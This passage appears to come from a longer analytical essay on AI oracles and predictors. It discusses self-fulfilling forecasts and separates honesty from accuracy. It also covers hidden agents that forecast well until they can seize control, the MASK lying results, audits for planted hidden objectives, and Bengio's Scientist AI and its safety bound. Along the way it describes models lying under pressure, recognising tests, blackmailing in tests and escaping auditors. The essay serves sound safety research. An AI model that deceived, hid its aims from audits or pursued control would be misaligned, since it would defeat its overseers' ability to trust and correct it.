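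Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, so that it doesn't have to choose one. For example, an entrepreneur might ask how likely her company is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if reported, so an oracle that reported just one would be deciding the company's chances for reasons that weren't in her question. Readers may narrow the reported set down and act on any part of it. The resulting chance of success must always lie within the set, and every value in the set must result from acting on some part of it. Several sets can meet these conditions, and the oracle reports the smallest, which always exists.

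For simple questions, if people respond to ranges in a reasonably regular way, the oracle's answer is a range between the chance without any forecast and the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach. In the bank example, where the chance of a run without a forecast is 20%, the range is 6% to 20%. If that chance were 60%, the range would be 60% to 94%. The oracle has no choice to make in either case. But the range of 6% to 20% doesn't tell readers that a forecast of 94% would also have come true. Heitzig offers a second version that includes every self-fulfilling forecast, which for this bank would give a range of 6% to 94%. This is even-handed but hardly useful to a customer deciding whether to withdraw their savings.

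The method also needs an accurate estimate of how people would react to each possible answer, including the many that nobody will announce. Heitzig notes that proper scoring rules can't easily reward honest reports of sets, so developers couldn't rely on ordinary accuracy training to produce them. A newspaper editor who knew the response function could publish 6%, which would be true once people had read it. A forecast of 94% would be equally accurate, so the editor would prefer 6% because bank runs hurt people.

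## What accuracy shows about what a system is trying to do

The newspaper editor picked the 6% forecast over an equally accurate one because bank runs hurt people. A predictor could output the same figure without any such reason and get the same score. Intent alignment, as Christiano defines it, depends on the system's reasons. A system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Accuracy is not a reliable criterion for this, because a system can be accurate without trying to do what its operator wants, and it can try to do so without being accurate.

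### Honest mistakes and dishonest accuracy

Suppose it rains on 30% of days. One forecaster has no instruments, so the best it can do for its operator is report 30% every day, which gives an expected Brier loss of 0.21. That loss is due to its lack of instruments rather than bad motives.

Another forecaster has satellite data good enough to put each day's chance of rain at either 5% or 95%. Its expected loss would be 0.0475 if it always reported honestly. But it wants a certain valley to flood without warning, so on one day in a thousand it reports 5% when the chance is 95%. This adds 0.81 to that day's expected loss but less than 0.001 to its average loss, which is still less than a quarter of the earlier, honest forecaster's.

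A system with the wrong aim may not need to give a false answer for a long time. A clerk who plans to rob a firm may keep perfect accounts for ten years, until someone hands him the key to the safe. Similarly, a system might predict well only so that its developers keep using it.

A forecaster's intent shows in the difference between what it reports and what it believes. Let *t* be the true chance of rain, *b* the forecaster's own estimate and *q* its report. The report's excess Brier loss is (*q* − *t*)², but its honesty depends on *q* − *b*. Suppose the forecaster believes 40% but reports 70% to frighten people, and the true chance happens to be 70%. The report is dishonest but perfectly accurate, with no excess loss, while an honest report of 40% would have had an excess loss of 0.09.

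Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured honesty and accuracy separately in language models. By their definition, a model lies if it states something other than what it believes so that someone will accept the statement as true, and it is inaccurate if the belief itself is false. Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers asked the model about the fact three times neutrally, and added two indirect questions if the answer was yes or no. They counted only consistent answers as a belief.

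A separate prompt then gives the model a reason to say something false. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure. In one, the model is privately given the facts and encouraged to tell the user something else. In another, it must continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. A language model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares the claims. On 150 examples that Ren and colleagues labelled by hand, the automatic verdicts matched theirs 86.4% of the time.

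Among ten leading models of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6% of the examples, GPT-4o lied in 44.5%, and Grok 2 lied most often, in 63%. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o about its earlier statements, its answers matched the benchmark's verdicts 83.6% of the time, so it could usually identify its own lies. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

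The scoring may explain part of that negative correlation. A model that answers neutral prompts inconsistently is treated as having no belief, so it cannot be counted as lying. Ren and colleagues found that larger models answer more consistently. But even if honesty did not fall with size, a developer could not infer honesty from accuracy.

MASK doesn't quite measure intent alignment either. A model that writes a false press statement on its operator's instructions is lying to the public, but it is doing what its operator wants. Some of the lying seems to come from instructions, because telling two Llama 2 models to be honest raised their honesty scores by 12.2% and 8.8%, though most of the lies remained.

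### Three systems with one record

A benchmark like MASK can detect a model that gives one answer when asked neutrally and another under pressure, but it can't detect a system that would lie if it had enough reason to and hasn't yet been in that situation.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues list nine ways a language model might work internally. They set aside four, such as a loose collection of rules of thumb, because they don't expect such models to predict well enough to match people on other tasks. The other five amount to three kinds of system. A pure predictor outputs its prediction of what its data source will show next. An accuracy seeker aims for good scores and chooses whichever outputs will achieve them, perhaps over many years. A hidden agent has some other goal and predicts well only to stay in use until it can achieve that goal.

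An agent that openly pursued a goal other than accurate prediction would predict badly, and training would correct it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think deception is the main way for a system without that goal to score well.

Suppose each kind of system forecasts electricity demand for the operator of a power grid.

| Occasion | Pure predictor | Accuracy seeker | Hidden agent |
|---|---|---|---|
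| Training on old records | Best estimate | Best estimate | Best estimate |
| An ordinary day in use | Best estimate | Best estimate | Best estimate |
| A false forecast would lead to rationing, which makes demand easy to predict | Best estimate | False forecast | Best estimate |
| A false forecast would get the system control of the power stations | Best estimate | False forecast, if control would make demand easier to predict | False forecast, if control would serve its goal |

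The operator's records come from the first two rows, where all three systems give the same answers. By Bayes' rule, the odds between a pure predictor and a hidden agent after seeing a record are

P(pure | record) / P(hidden | record) = [P(pure) / P(hidden)] × [P(record | pure) / P(record | hidden)]

The last fraction is 1, because both systems would have produced this record. Someone who thought a pure predictor was a hundred times more likely than a hidden agent before the first forecast should still think so after a million perfect forecasts. The record rules out incompetent systems, but it doesn't help us choose between these three.

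If the operator checks one in a hundred forecasts at random, a hidden agent that needs to give only one false answer will escape detection 99% of the time. The agent may also be able to recognize the forecasts that nobody can check. Hubinger and colleagues are wary of any plan to contain such a system once it exists and would rather prevent training from creating one.

Another possible test is to fill a prompt with examples of the system behaving badly. A pure predictor should continue the pattern, because bad behaviour is the likeliest continuation, while an agent with good aims should stop it. But a hidden agent that knew how a predictor would respond could respond the same way. The odds that the system is a pure predictor therefore depend mostly on which kind of system training tends to produce.

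### Whether hard prediction produces goals

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of friendliness*, argued that an oracle needs a powerful optimization process merely to acquire its knowledge, so building one raises the same problems as building an AI that acts. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, two researchers who reject his conclusion, set out his reasoning step by step. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, they give roughly this version:

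1. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about where to direct attention and what to think about.
2. These decisions must serve a goal, which is to predict accurately.
3. Most goals are easiest to achieve after gaining complete control over humanity and its resources.
4. The part of the system that directs attention will recognize this and try to gain control.

Others have since argued that a strong predictor makes thousands of choices every second about which inputs to weigh and which calculations to run, and that training has shaped all of them to improve its predictions. If the system then becomes able to break into the computer that runs it and obtain more processing power, they argue, doing so would be a natural extension of what it already does.

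Both arguments depend on the assumption that a system good at choosing its next calculation will also treat the state of the outside world as something it can choose. A chess program divides its time between possible moves very efficiently, but it never considers bribing its opponent, because its options are all chess moves. A general predictor, unlike a chess program, would have information about computers and people, but that information doesn't by itself add to the options the predictor compares.

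Cohen and Hutter develop this objection. The part of the system that directs attention needs some model of what its choices lead to. In the simpler model, those choices affect only the current calculation, which ends when the system outputs a prediction. In the more complicated model, they also affect a computer on Earth and, through it, everything else. The simpler model fits everything that has happened so far, because no choice has visibly affected anything outside a calculation before that calculation finished. If the system is biased toward simple explanations, nothing would lead it to adopt the more complicated model.

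Cohen and Hutter argue that comparing options always adds complexity to a system's model, even if the system already needs a good model of Earth, including the computer, to predict people. A description of Earth covers only the choices the system actually makes. To compare options, the system would also have to represent what would follow from the choices it doesn't make.

Their answer is persuasive for a system that has only predicted from fixed data. It is weaker for one trained on a lot of text about AI systems, including itself. It fails once developers connect the system to tools, because its outputs then have visible effects on the world and the simpler model no longer fits its observations.

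Another objection is that training would remove a hidden agent before it became competent. Gradient descent, the usual training method, makes many small adjustments that each reduce the loss. Before a system could reliably tell training from use, it would sometimes mistake training for use and distort a prediction for its own purposes, and training could then correct it. If this happened once in a million predictions, a trillion training predictions would contain a million of these errors, and each correction would weaken whatever had caused them.

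Critics add that a system could also predict perfectly in training and then crash or display a picture of a paperclip once deployed. Such systems fit the training record as well as a hidden agent does, but nobody expects training to produce them.

Defenders of the original argument reply that a hidden agent need not make any such errors. While it understands little, it predicts normally because it can't think of a better way to get what it wants. By the time it can influence anything, it also understands that it should wait. The defenders assume that a goal can survive all of training without affecting any answer, and they don't explain where the goal came from. The critics assume that a system would try to exploit the difference between training and use before it could reliably recognize that difference. No experiment has settled which comes first in large models.

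### The case for imitating humans

Cohen and Hutter's main argument concerns imitation learning, in which a system learns to predict what a person would do and then does it. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took over and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of a human, and training strongly favours accurate imitation.

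This is the no-room argument applied to people, and it has the same gap, because an imitator could be excellent on average and still fail on the one occasion that mattered. Cohen and Hutter therefore also try to show that nothing inside the system would cause such a failure. They answer six arguments that something would, including Yudkowsky's.

According to one argument, "achieve this goal" is a simpler idea than "achieve it as a human would", so an imitator might learn to pursue goals with inhuman thoroughness. Cohen and Hutter reply that no human pursues a goal by taking over the world to make sure of success, so even moderately good imitators could tell human behavior from this kind of behavior. Another argument is that a system able to simulate human planning must contain a planner, which might make plans of its own. Cohen and Hutter point out that calculating which emails would get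 computers manufactured doesn't send them. The plan remains a set of numbers in memory unless something else in the system carries it out.

They also consider that an imitator might take itself for the AI in a story about an AI takeover. The story's human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so an accurate continuation wouldn't contain a plan that works. This seems right about takeovers, but an AI can also do smaller harms that human authors do understand, such as blackmail. Anthropic attributes its models' blackmail in tests partly to stories of this kind.

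Cohen and Hutter respond to Christiano's argument about simulators in other universes with a rival hypothesis. If the simulators choose which worlds to broadcast by sampling from a range of important, exploitable ones, a predictor could instead assume that its data come directly from that range. This hypothesis should be simpler because it leaves out the simulators. Cohen and Hutter add that if the version with simulators were simpler, we should believe it about our own world. A defender of Christiano's argument could answer that "important and exploitable" takes many bits to define from scratch, whereas the inhabitants of a simple universe would work out its meaning for themselves. Nobody has calculated which description is shorter.

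Their most specific reply concerns deception. For a deceptive system to pass training as an imitator, one part of it must calculate what a human would do, and another must decide to go along with this for now. During training, the deciding part only ever approves the imitation. A constant "yes" would work just as well, so training does nothing to preserve the deciding part and should gradually repurpose its parameters for something more useful. They compare this to a network that learns to identify both the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording. If developers then train it only on pictures, its ability to recognize artists will decay.

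Cohen and Hutter admit that this reply isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. If the same parameters serve both parts, the deciding part may be harder to remove, although they expect it to decay in that case too. The reply also assumes that training continues long enough for the decay to happen.

Even if all their replies succeed, they apply only to systems that imitate humans. Forecasting the weather or share prices doesn't mean imitating a person, and much of the text that a language model learns to predict now comes from other AIs. Cohen and Hutter themselves consider long-term planning agents trained by reinforcement learning a serious extinction risk. Developers now train nearly every leading language model with some reinforcement learning after it has learned to predict text.

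### Whether prediction is a simple goal

Hubinger and colleagues compare how much information each kind of system would have to store about its goal. All three kinds need an equally detailed model of the world, so the model doesn't affect the comparison. A system that pursues human preferences must also store those preferences, or at least where to find them in its model of the world, which could take many bits. A hidden agent avoids this by storing a short goal of its own and working out during training what its developers want to see. If training favours simple systems, it may favour the hidden agent.

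Prediction narrows this gap because a system that already has a model of the world needs very little extra information to minimize its prediction loss. An honest predictor might therefore be about as simple as a hidden agent. Suppose, as with the universal prior, that every extra bit needed to specify a system halves the chance that training produces it. If specifying human preferences takes 100 more bits than specifying the hidden agent's goal, training is about 10³⁰ times as likely to produce the hidden agent as a system that pursues those preferences. If specifying prediction takes only three more bits, the hidden agent is eight times as likely as the honest predictor. These figures are invented to show why the choice of goal could matter so much.

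The complication is what Hubinger and colleagues call the model's camera, the process that turns events in the world into training data. A predictor must infer where its data come from using the data it has seen. The simplest approach is probably to consider every possible source, including simulations run by other beings, but this brings back the malign prior. To rule out simulated sources, the predictor must store extra information. A hidden agent needn't store this information, since it can work out which predictions would gain it the most power. But the agent needs its own camera, in the sense of some way to tell how well its goal is being met. Which system is simpler depends on which camera is simpler, and nobody knows how to measure that. Hubinger and colleagues suggest collecting training data as straightforwardly as possible, so that the predictor's camera is easier to describe.

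They give two further reasons for optimism. Training on text rewards the model for predicting the next word, not for anything that happens later, so it doesn't directly encourage long-term goals. It also gives the model less reason than most other training to work out its own situation, which a hidden agent would have to do. A reader questioned the second point because developers filter their data more and more heavily, and a model might predict filtered data better if it understood who filtered it and why. Evan Hubinger agreed that such understanding helps with prediction, but thought it helped less than in reinforcement learning.

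The first reason also has a limit. To predict people, a model has to represent how they plan years ahead, and later training could lead the model to use that representation for its own planning. Hubinger and colleagues say it is very hard to know whether a model trained on human feedback is still a predictor, now predicting a particularly helpful character, or has become an agent that seeks reward. Their simplicity argument is therefore strongest for base models. It also assumes that training selects for short descriptions, and they acknowledge that the order in which a model learns things may matter more.

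### Searching for hidden aims

Researchers can test whether they would notice a hidden aim by planting one. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a secret behaviour and conceal it, and others try to identify it. The best-known early example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and other researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in that game discovered the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in its scoring.

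A game between human teams is hard to repeat, because people can't search again for a secret they already know. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI investigator and built 56 models for it to examine. They chose 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. In each attempt, the investigator questioned a model at length and made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools.

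The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58% of the time with the best extra tool. That tool sent the model many varied openings of plain text and collected its continuations, without looking inside the model.

Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity helped less, and their effect depended on the model's training. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the rate by three to four percentage points. One tool, which pushed a model's internal activity towards honesty, reduced the overall rate to 22.3%, because the models then often confessed to faults they didn't have and the investigator followed false leads.

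The models hardest to investigate were trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confession. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded on these models only 22.2% of the time, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

These rates limit how reassuring a clean audit can be. Suppose audits never raise false alarms, and a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden aim. If audits detect 58% of hidden aims, a clean audit lowers that chance to about 2.2%. If they detect only 22%, it lowers the chance to about 3.9%.

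Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words have improved since the first games. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, the numbers that other model computes while processing text. One of its tests used a model from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) that had a secret word and would not reveal it. The new method recovered the secret 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool of this kind. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published in November, reports that such tools do not yet clearly help AI investigators, which fits the AuditBench results.

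In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues presented another approach in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a game in which auditors tried to identify a model's single hidden motivation, which made it put chocolate in every recipe, ask for tips and do dozens of other odd things. Without access to the training data, auditors identified the motivation 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it.

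The same tool's descriptions contained signs that models recognize tests without mentioning it. These signs appeared on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. A model that can tell tests from real use has one of the abilities a hidden agent would need, though an honest model could have it too. The descriptions can also be wrong. Anthropic found that they sometimes mention phrases that don't appear in the text the model was reading, and a false claim about the model's motives would be harder to detect. The describer is trained to reconstruct activations, which is itself a prediction task, and accuracy on that task doesn't guarantee that its descriptions are true.

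In all these games, researchers planted the aims. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can vary greatly with how a behaviour is planted, and that a tool that finds planted behaviours may or may not find natural ones. Natural aims might be harder to find, because planting an aim through brief extra training tends to change a small, recognizable part of a model. The investigators also know that there is something to find. A hidden agent would also differ from the saboteur in Anthropic's January 2026 study, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, because it would not act openly.

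Some researchers are more hopeful about understanding models from the inside. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire claims that most neurons in large language models have one understandable function, with a preliminary estimate of about 90% for one model, Qwen3-32B. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the subject, describes this claim as important but partly overstated, and as unlikely to solve interpretability soon. Even a complete list of what each neuron does might not show what the whole system is trying to do.

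Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how neural networks work, but now concentrates on research that could help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that written reasoning has become a poorer guide to what models are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that monitor a model's internal activity directly. Another reason is that models have misbehaved in real incidents, and investigators want to know what led to those actions. Since auditors with such tools still miss most of the aims that researchers plant, developers can use evidence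 from inside a model to support or challenge other evidence about its aims, but they cannot yet rely on it alone.

### When a predictor has no aim to get wrong

A defender of the accuracy criterion may reply that this search is misguided because a pure predictor has no aims. A weather model, for example, solves equations for air and water. On this view, asking what the model is trying to do makes no more sense than asking the same of a thermometer, so inaccuracy is the only thing that can be wrong with it.

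This is correct for systems whose workings people can inspect. The programmers of a weather model can see that it calculates the next day's pressure from today's, without taking into account the effects of publishing the forecast. The same would be true of an oracle that searched a model of the world for a fixed number of steps and output the best answer it found, without calculating the answer's effects. Its answers could be wrong or harmful, but it couldn't set out to manipulate anyone, because that requires working out how people will react to what it says.

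Calling a large neural network a pure predictor describes the job its developers gave it. The defender can't assume that it does this job the way a weather model does, because that is the question in dispute. One can test the claim by changing what an answer would lead to while keeping the evidence the same. A system without aims should give the same answer each time. Marks, Lindsey and Olah's coin-flip experiment was such a test. Only the assistant clearly favoured the outcome it preferred, so the defender's reply fits the base model better. Passing such a test is still weak evidence about how a system would behave in untested situations.

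Where the reply holds, it changes the criterion. A system without aims isn't trying to do anything. Its accuracy can make it useful and its lack of aims can make it safer, but neither makes it aligned in Christiano's sense.

A predictor without aims could also create a system that has them. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a powerful predictor might solve a hard problem by searching for a program that solves it and then running that program. An aligned agent would avoid running a dangerous program because of the harm it could do, but a pure predictor would have no reason to avoid it. They suggest having the model reason in many small written steps, so that no single step is powerful enough to contain a whole search. This precaution becomes less effective as models get better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning.

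## A safety case built on honest prediction

Auditors cannot yet confirm that a finished predictor has no hidden aim. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to train predictors so that they are very unlikely to develop one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues, proposed a system called Scientist AI. Later that year, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it.

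In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue formally that the conditions that make this predictor accurate also make a dangerous version of it rare.

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio traced the recent misbehaviour of AI agents to two stages of training. Models first learn to imitate people, who write in pursuit of goals, and then learn by trial and error to do whatever earns a reward. Scientist AI is designed to replace both stages.

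### Keeping claims apart from facts

Scientist AI would learn from much the same text as a language model, but a program would first rewrite most sentences as records that somebody said something. For example, "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" would become a record that the Flat Earth Society's website stated this in 2025. That record is true even though the claim is false. The program would keep a plain factual form for direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) explained that even claims in scientific papers count as things that somebody wrote.

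The predictor then learns to explain these records. Another component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might account for a record, and the predictor gives each statement a probability. If the record is that somebody claimed X, the Explainer must include X among its proposals. Training therefore makes the predictor estimate whether claims are true, even in subjects where the data contain only people's opinions.

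Suppose the predictor starts with an 80% chance that a dam is sound. The owner's spokesman would always call a sound dam sound, and would call an unsound one sound 90% of the time. A text predictor asked what he will say should therefore give "sound" a probability of 98%. If he does say it, the chance that the dam is sound rises only from 80% to 82%. A verdict of "sound" from an independent inspector, who calls 95% of sound dams and 5% of unsound ones sound, would raise it to 99%. The rewritten data let a user ask whether the dam is sound instead of what the spokesman will say.

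This works only if the factual form keeps its ordinary meaning. Most verified facts come from mathematics, computing and the natural sciences, but people also want to ask about politics and psychology. Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026 that the verified facts matter mainly because they teach the system this form. The host, Rob Wiblin, said he could imagine the method either working well on other subjects or failing. Bengio answered that if it failed, the system would be uncertain, giving probabilities far from 0 and 1.

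The predictor could also be confidently wrong if the factual form came to mean "a well-informed person would say X". It would then resemble the reporter in the SmartVault example that repeats what people believe. Bengio and colleagues argue that facts make shorter explanations. A single property of a chemical compound can account for what many people have written about it in many contexts, whereas an explanation based on what people say must cover each context separately. They present this as an assumption and suggest testing whether answers stay the same when someone paraphrases or translates a question. In his talk, Bengio said he could not completely rule out that the meaning would drift. The argument is weakest where nearly everyone shares a mistake, because "people believe X" then explains the records about as well as X does.

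### Honest, but not always right

The predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior, the probability obtained by updating a prior on the data. If *D* is the fixed training data, the right answer to a question about *y* in context *x* is *P*(*y* | *x*, *D*). The training loss must be zero when the predictor gives this answer to every question in a fixed set, and positive otherwise.

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it is calibrated and non-strategic. Its answers depend on its prior, its data and the range of explanations it considers, and not on the effects those answers would have. Such a predictor can still be wrong about the world. If a dam has a 99% chance of failing tonight because of a crack that nobody has measured, but the available data support an estimate of only 1%, an honest predictor would give 1%.

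| Predictor | Its own estimate | Its report | Distance from the posterior | Distance from the true chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the posterior exactly | 1% | 1% | 0 points | 98 points |
| Lacks the computing power to do so | 3% | 3% | 2 points | 96 points |
| Exaggerates to alarm the owner | 1% | 3% | 2 points | 96 points |
| Guesses without evidence | 99% | 99% | 98 points | 0 points |

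The first predictor is perfect by the paper's standard but useless to the people below the dam. The second and third give the same report, so a loss that measures distance from the posterior is the same for both, although only the third is strategic. MASK compared models' statements with the models' beliefs, a method that could in principle tell these two apart.

The paper also defines an accurate predictor as one that approaches the posterior, understands questions as people intend them, and is rarely much more confident than the posterior warrants. For example, it should rarely report more than 95% when the posterior is below 90%. Bengio and colleagues prove that the share of such overconfident answers shrinks to zero with enough training, but this follows almost immediately from their assumption that the predictor approaches the posterior on the questions people ask. The result also applies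 only to the share of overconfident answers, so one important answer could remain overconfident for a long time.

Choosing the posterior as the target answers the objection that prediction is undefined without a prior. But it makes accuracy harder to check, because nobody can calculate the exact posterior for a large body of text. The paper states what the loss must achieve and leaves how to approximate the posterior efficiently to future work.

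The prior favours short descriptions of how the world works, so Christiano's worry about malign priors applies here too. Bengio and colleagues reply that if a hidden schemer became the best explanation of the data, people could find it by asking the predictor for its explanations, and the predictor's answers would show a high risk of harm. This reply is good if the schemer is an ordinary part of the world being described, but weaker against simulators who choose the predictor's answers, because they would also choose its answers about harm. Since the paper measures danger by the posterior's own probabilities, a predictor that matched a corrupted posterior could count as safe.

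### Training that ignores consequences

Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove any reward for steering the world. The loss, the updates and the choice between saved versions of the model must not depend on the effects of the predictor's published answers, whether the developers observe those effects or anyone merely predicts them.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that earlier researchers expected to use reinforcement learning to train oracles for accuracy on future predictions, which would reward an oracle for lying now if the lie made its later predictions more accurate. Scientist AI would learn only from data that already exist. It could still forecast the results of an action, such as publishing its own answer, but training would never reward it for causing those results.

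The rule forbids a company even from releasing two versions of a predictor and keeping the one whose customers made better decisions. The developers may record what happened after a release and add those records to the data for a later predictor, but only as observations to be explained.

The paper also states the rule formally. When possible futures that share the same past and are equally probable under the prior are exchanged, consequence-invariant training must treat a predictor and its exchanged counterpart alike. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a marker that starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time. Publishing a forecast of the next step changes the chance of moving right, which always stays between 25% and 75%. A predictor that steers the marker to +5 from everywhere must push it right at both −3 and +3. A predictor with the required symmetry cannot do this,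 because if it pushes the marker right at +3, it must push it equally to the left at −3.

It could still steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image. More generally, the protection depends on how many equally probable alternatives a harmful outcome has, and on whether the predictor's language can express them. The paper doesn't analyse this. It proves that the exact posterior has the symmetry, but requires the symmetry only of training, because imperfect predictors will make lopsided errors. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement is strong and hard to check from outside. Even if training meets it, the predictor may not be the consequence-blind oracle that Hudson and Treutlein want, because a predictor can develop an aim that training doesn't reward.

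### The guardrail

A separate program, the scaffold, decides which answers to release. Before releasing an answer, it queries the same predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It converts both probabilities to log odds and withholds the answer if release would increase the log odds of harm by at least a set threshold. The table uses natural logarithms and an illustrative threshold of 1.

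| Chance of harm if withheld | Chance of harm if released | Increase in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 in 10,000 | 0.18 | Release |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 | 2.30 | Withhold |
| 50% | 70% | 0.85 | Release |

The last row shows why one threshold may not suit every case. An answer that raises the chance of a flood from 50% to 70% would do far more expected damage than either of the other answers, yet the guardrail releases it. The rule is also cautious only if withholding an answer is safer than giving it, which would not be true of a warning about the dam.

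The predictor may not need values of its own, but people have to decide what the system around it treats as harm and how much risk it allows. Bengio and colleagues say that specifying harm well enough to withstand optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, though they think an imperfect definition is enough for a guardrail.

Small risks can also add up. Suppose a harm has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, and 1,000 answers each raise its log-odds by 0.01. The guardrail would release all of them. If the increases add together, the odds grow about 22,000-fold and the chance of harm reaches 2%. The paper therefore needs the further assumption that a guardrail based on the exact posterior would keep the total risk of a deployment below an acceptable limit.

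The scaffold also deals with forecasts that change events. The predictor only answers questions such as "How likely is a bank run if the published forecast is 6%?" The scaffold then looks for forecasts that would come true and chooses among them by written criteria, such as the least predicted harm. If no forecast would come true exactly, it can choose one that comes close. It would prefer the calm forecast for the same reason as the newspaper editor, and auditors could read that reason in its code. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call accurate answers to such hypothetical questions an open problem in *The Scientist AI*, a plain-language overview from LawZero. As with the unbuilt spillway, nobody observes what would have followed from the forecasts the newspaper didn't publish.

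### The bound on dangerous predictors

The paper shows in an appendix that a predictor that matched the posterior exactly would be safe by the paper's standard, as long as a guardrail based on the posterior is safe. This resembles the argument that a perfect predictor has no freedom to steer. Theorem 5.26 is more ambitious because it covers imperfect predictors, and nobody can build a perfect one.

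In the theorem, a predictor counts as dangerous, whatever its motive, if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the risk of the specified harm by more than the acceptable limit, compared with a system that never answers. We can divide all possible predictors into narrow bands, so that those in the same band have nearly the same training loss.

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's numbers are still random.
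- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within any band.

At every stage of training, the theorem states,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

| Band | Dangerous share before training | Growth factor | Dangerous share after training | Share of trained predictors in this band |
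|---|---|---|---|---|
| High loss | 0.1 per billion | 10 | 1 per billion | 10% |
| Middle | 1 per billion | 1,000 | 1,000 per billion | 20% |
| Low loss | 0.2 per billion | 100 | 20 per billion | 70% |

The overall probability is 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 20, or about 214 per billion. The bound of 1,000 per billion is higher because it combines the worst starting share with the worst growth factor. The proof is the same calculation with symbols instead of numbers. In every band, the dangerous share after training is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the weighted average of these shares is too.

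If C_bad were a billion, the bound would be 1, and no probability exceeds 1. So the theorem is correct but easy to prove, and the safety case depends on two numbers that nobody can calculate directly.

| Claim | Support in the paper |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proof |
| The probability of danger is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proof, given a limit on growth within each band |
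| Both factors are small | Informal argument, plus a more detailed bound with its own assumptions |
| The predictor approaches the posterior on the questions people ask | Assumption |
| Factual sentences keep their intended meaning | Assumption with informal arguments |
| A guardrail using the exact posterior is safe enough | Assumption |

### Why the two factors might be small

Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be small because serious harm would require many errors that fit together. They imagine the predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot. To make 100 healthy users seriously ill, the chatbot might need to send each of them 100 harmful messages, and the guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio's talk used Go as an example. If only 1% of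 moves are good, a player who moves at random has a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of choosing a good one 100 times in a row.

An appendix replaces the assumption of independent errors with a geometric argument. Suppose a predictor's errors can vary in 10,000 independent directions, of which 100 matter for a certain harm. If the errors point in a random direction, on average 1% of their total squared size falls within those 100. If causing the harm requires 10%, the paper's formula gives less than 10⁻³¹³ as the share of possible error directions that are dangerous.

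These tiny numbers depend on errors having separate causes. Suppose one predictor in a million has learned to treat a certain style of flattery as harmless. That one fault could produce all 10,000 errors in the chatbot example, making the dangerous share about one in a million. With C_bad at 1,000, the bound would then be one in a thousand. The paper acknowledges that its theorem doesn't assume independence, and that its geometric argument weakens if harmful errors lie in directions that the loss hardly penalizes. If predictors typically put 10% of their error into the harmful directions, the calculation above no longer gives a useful bound.

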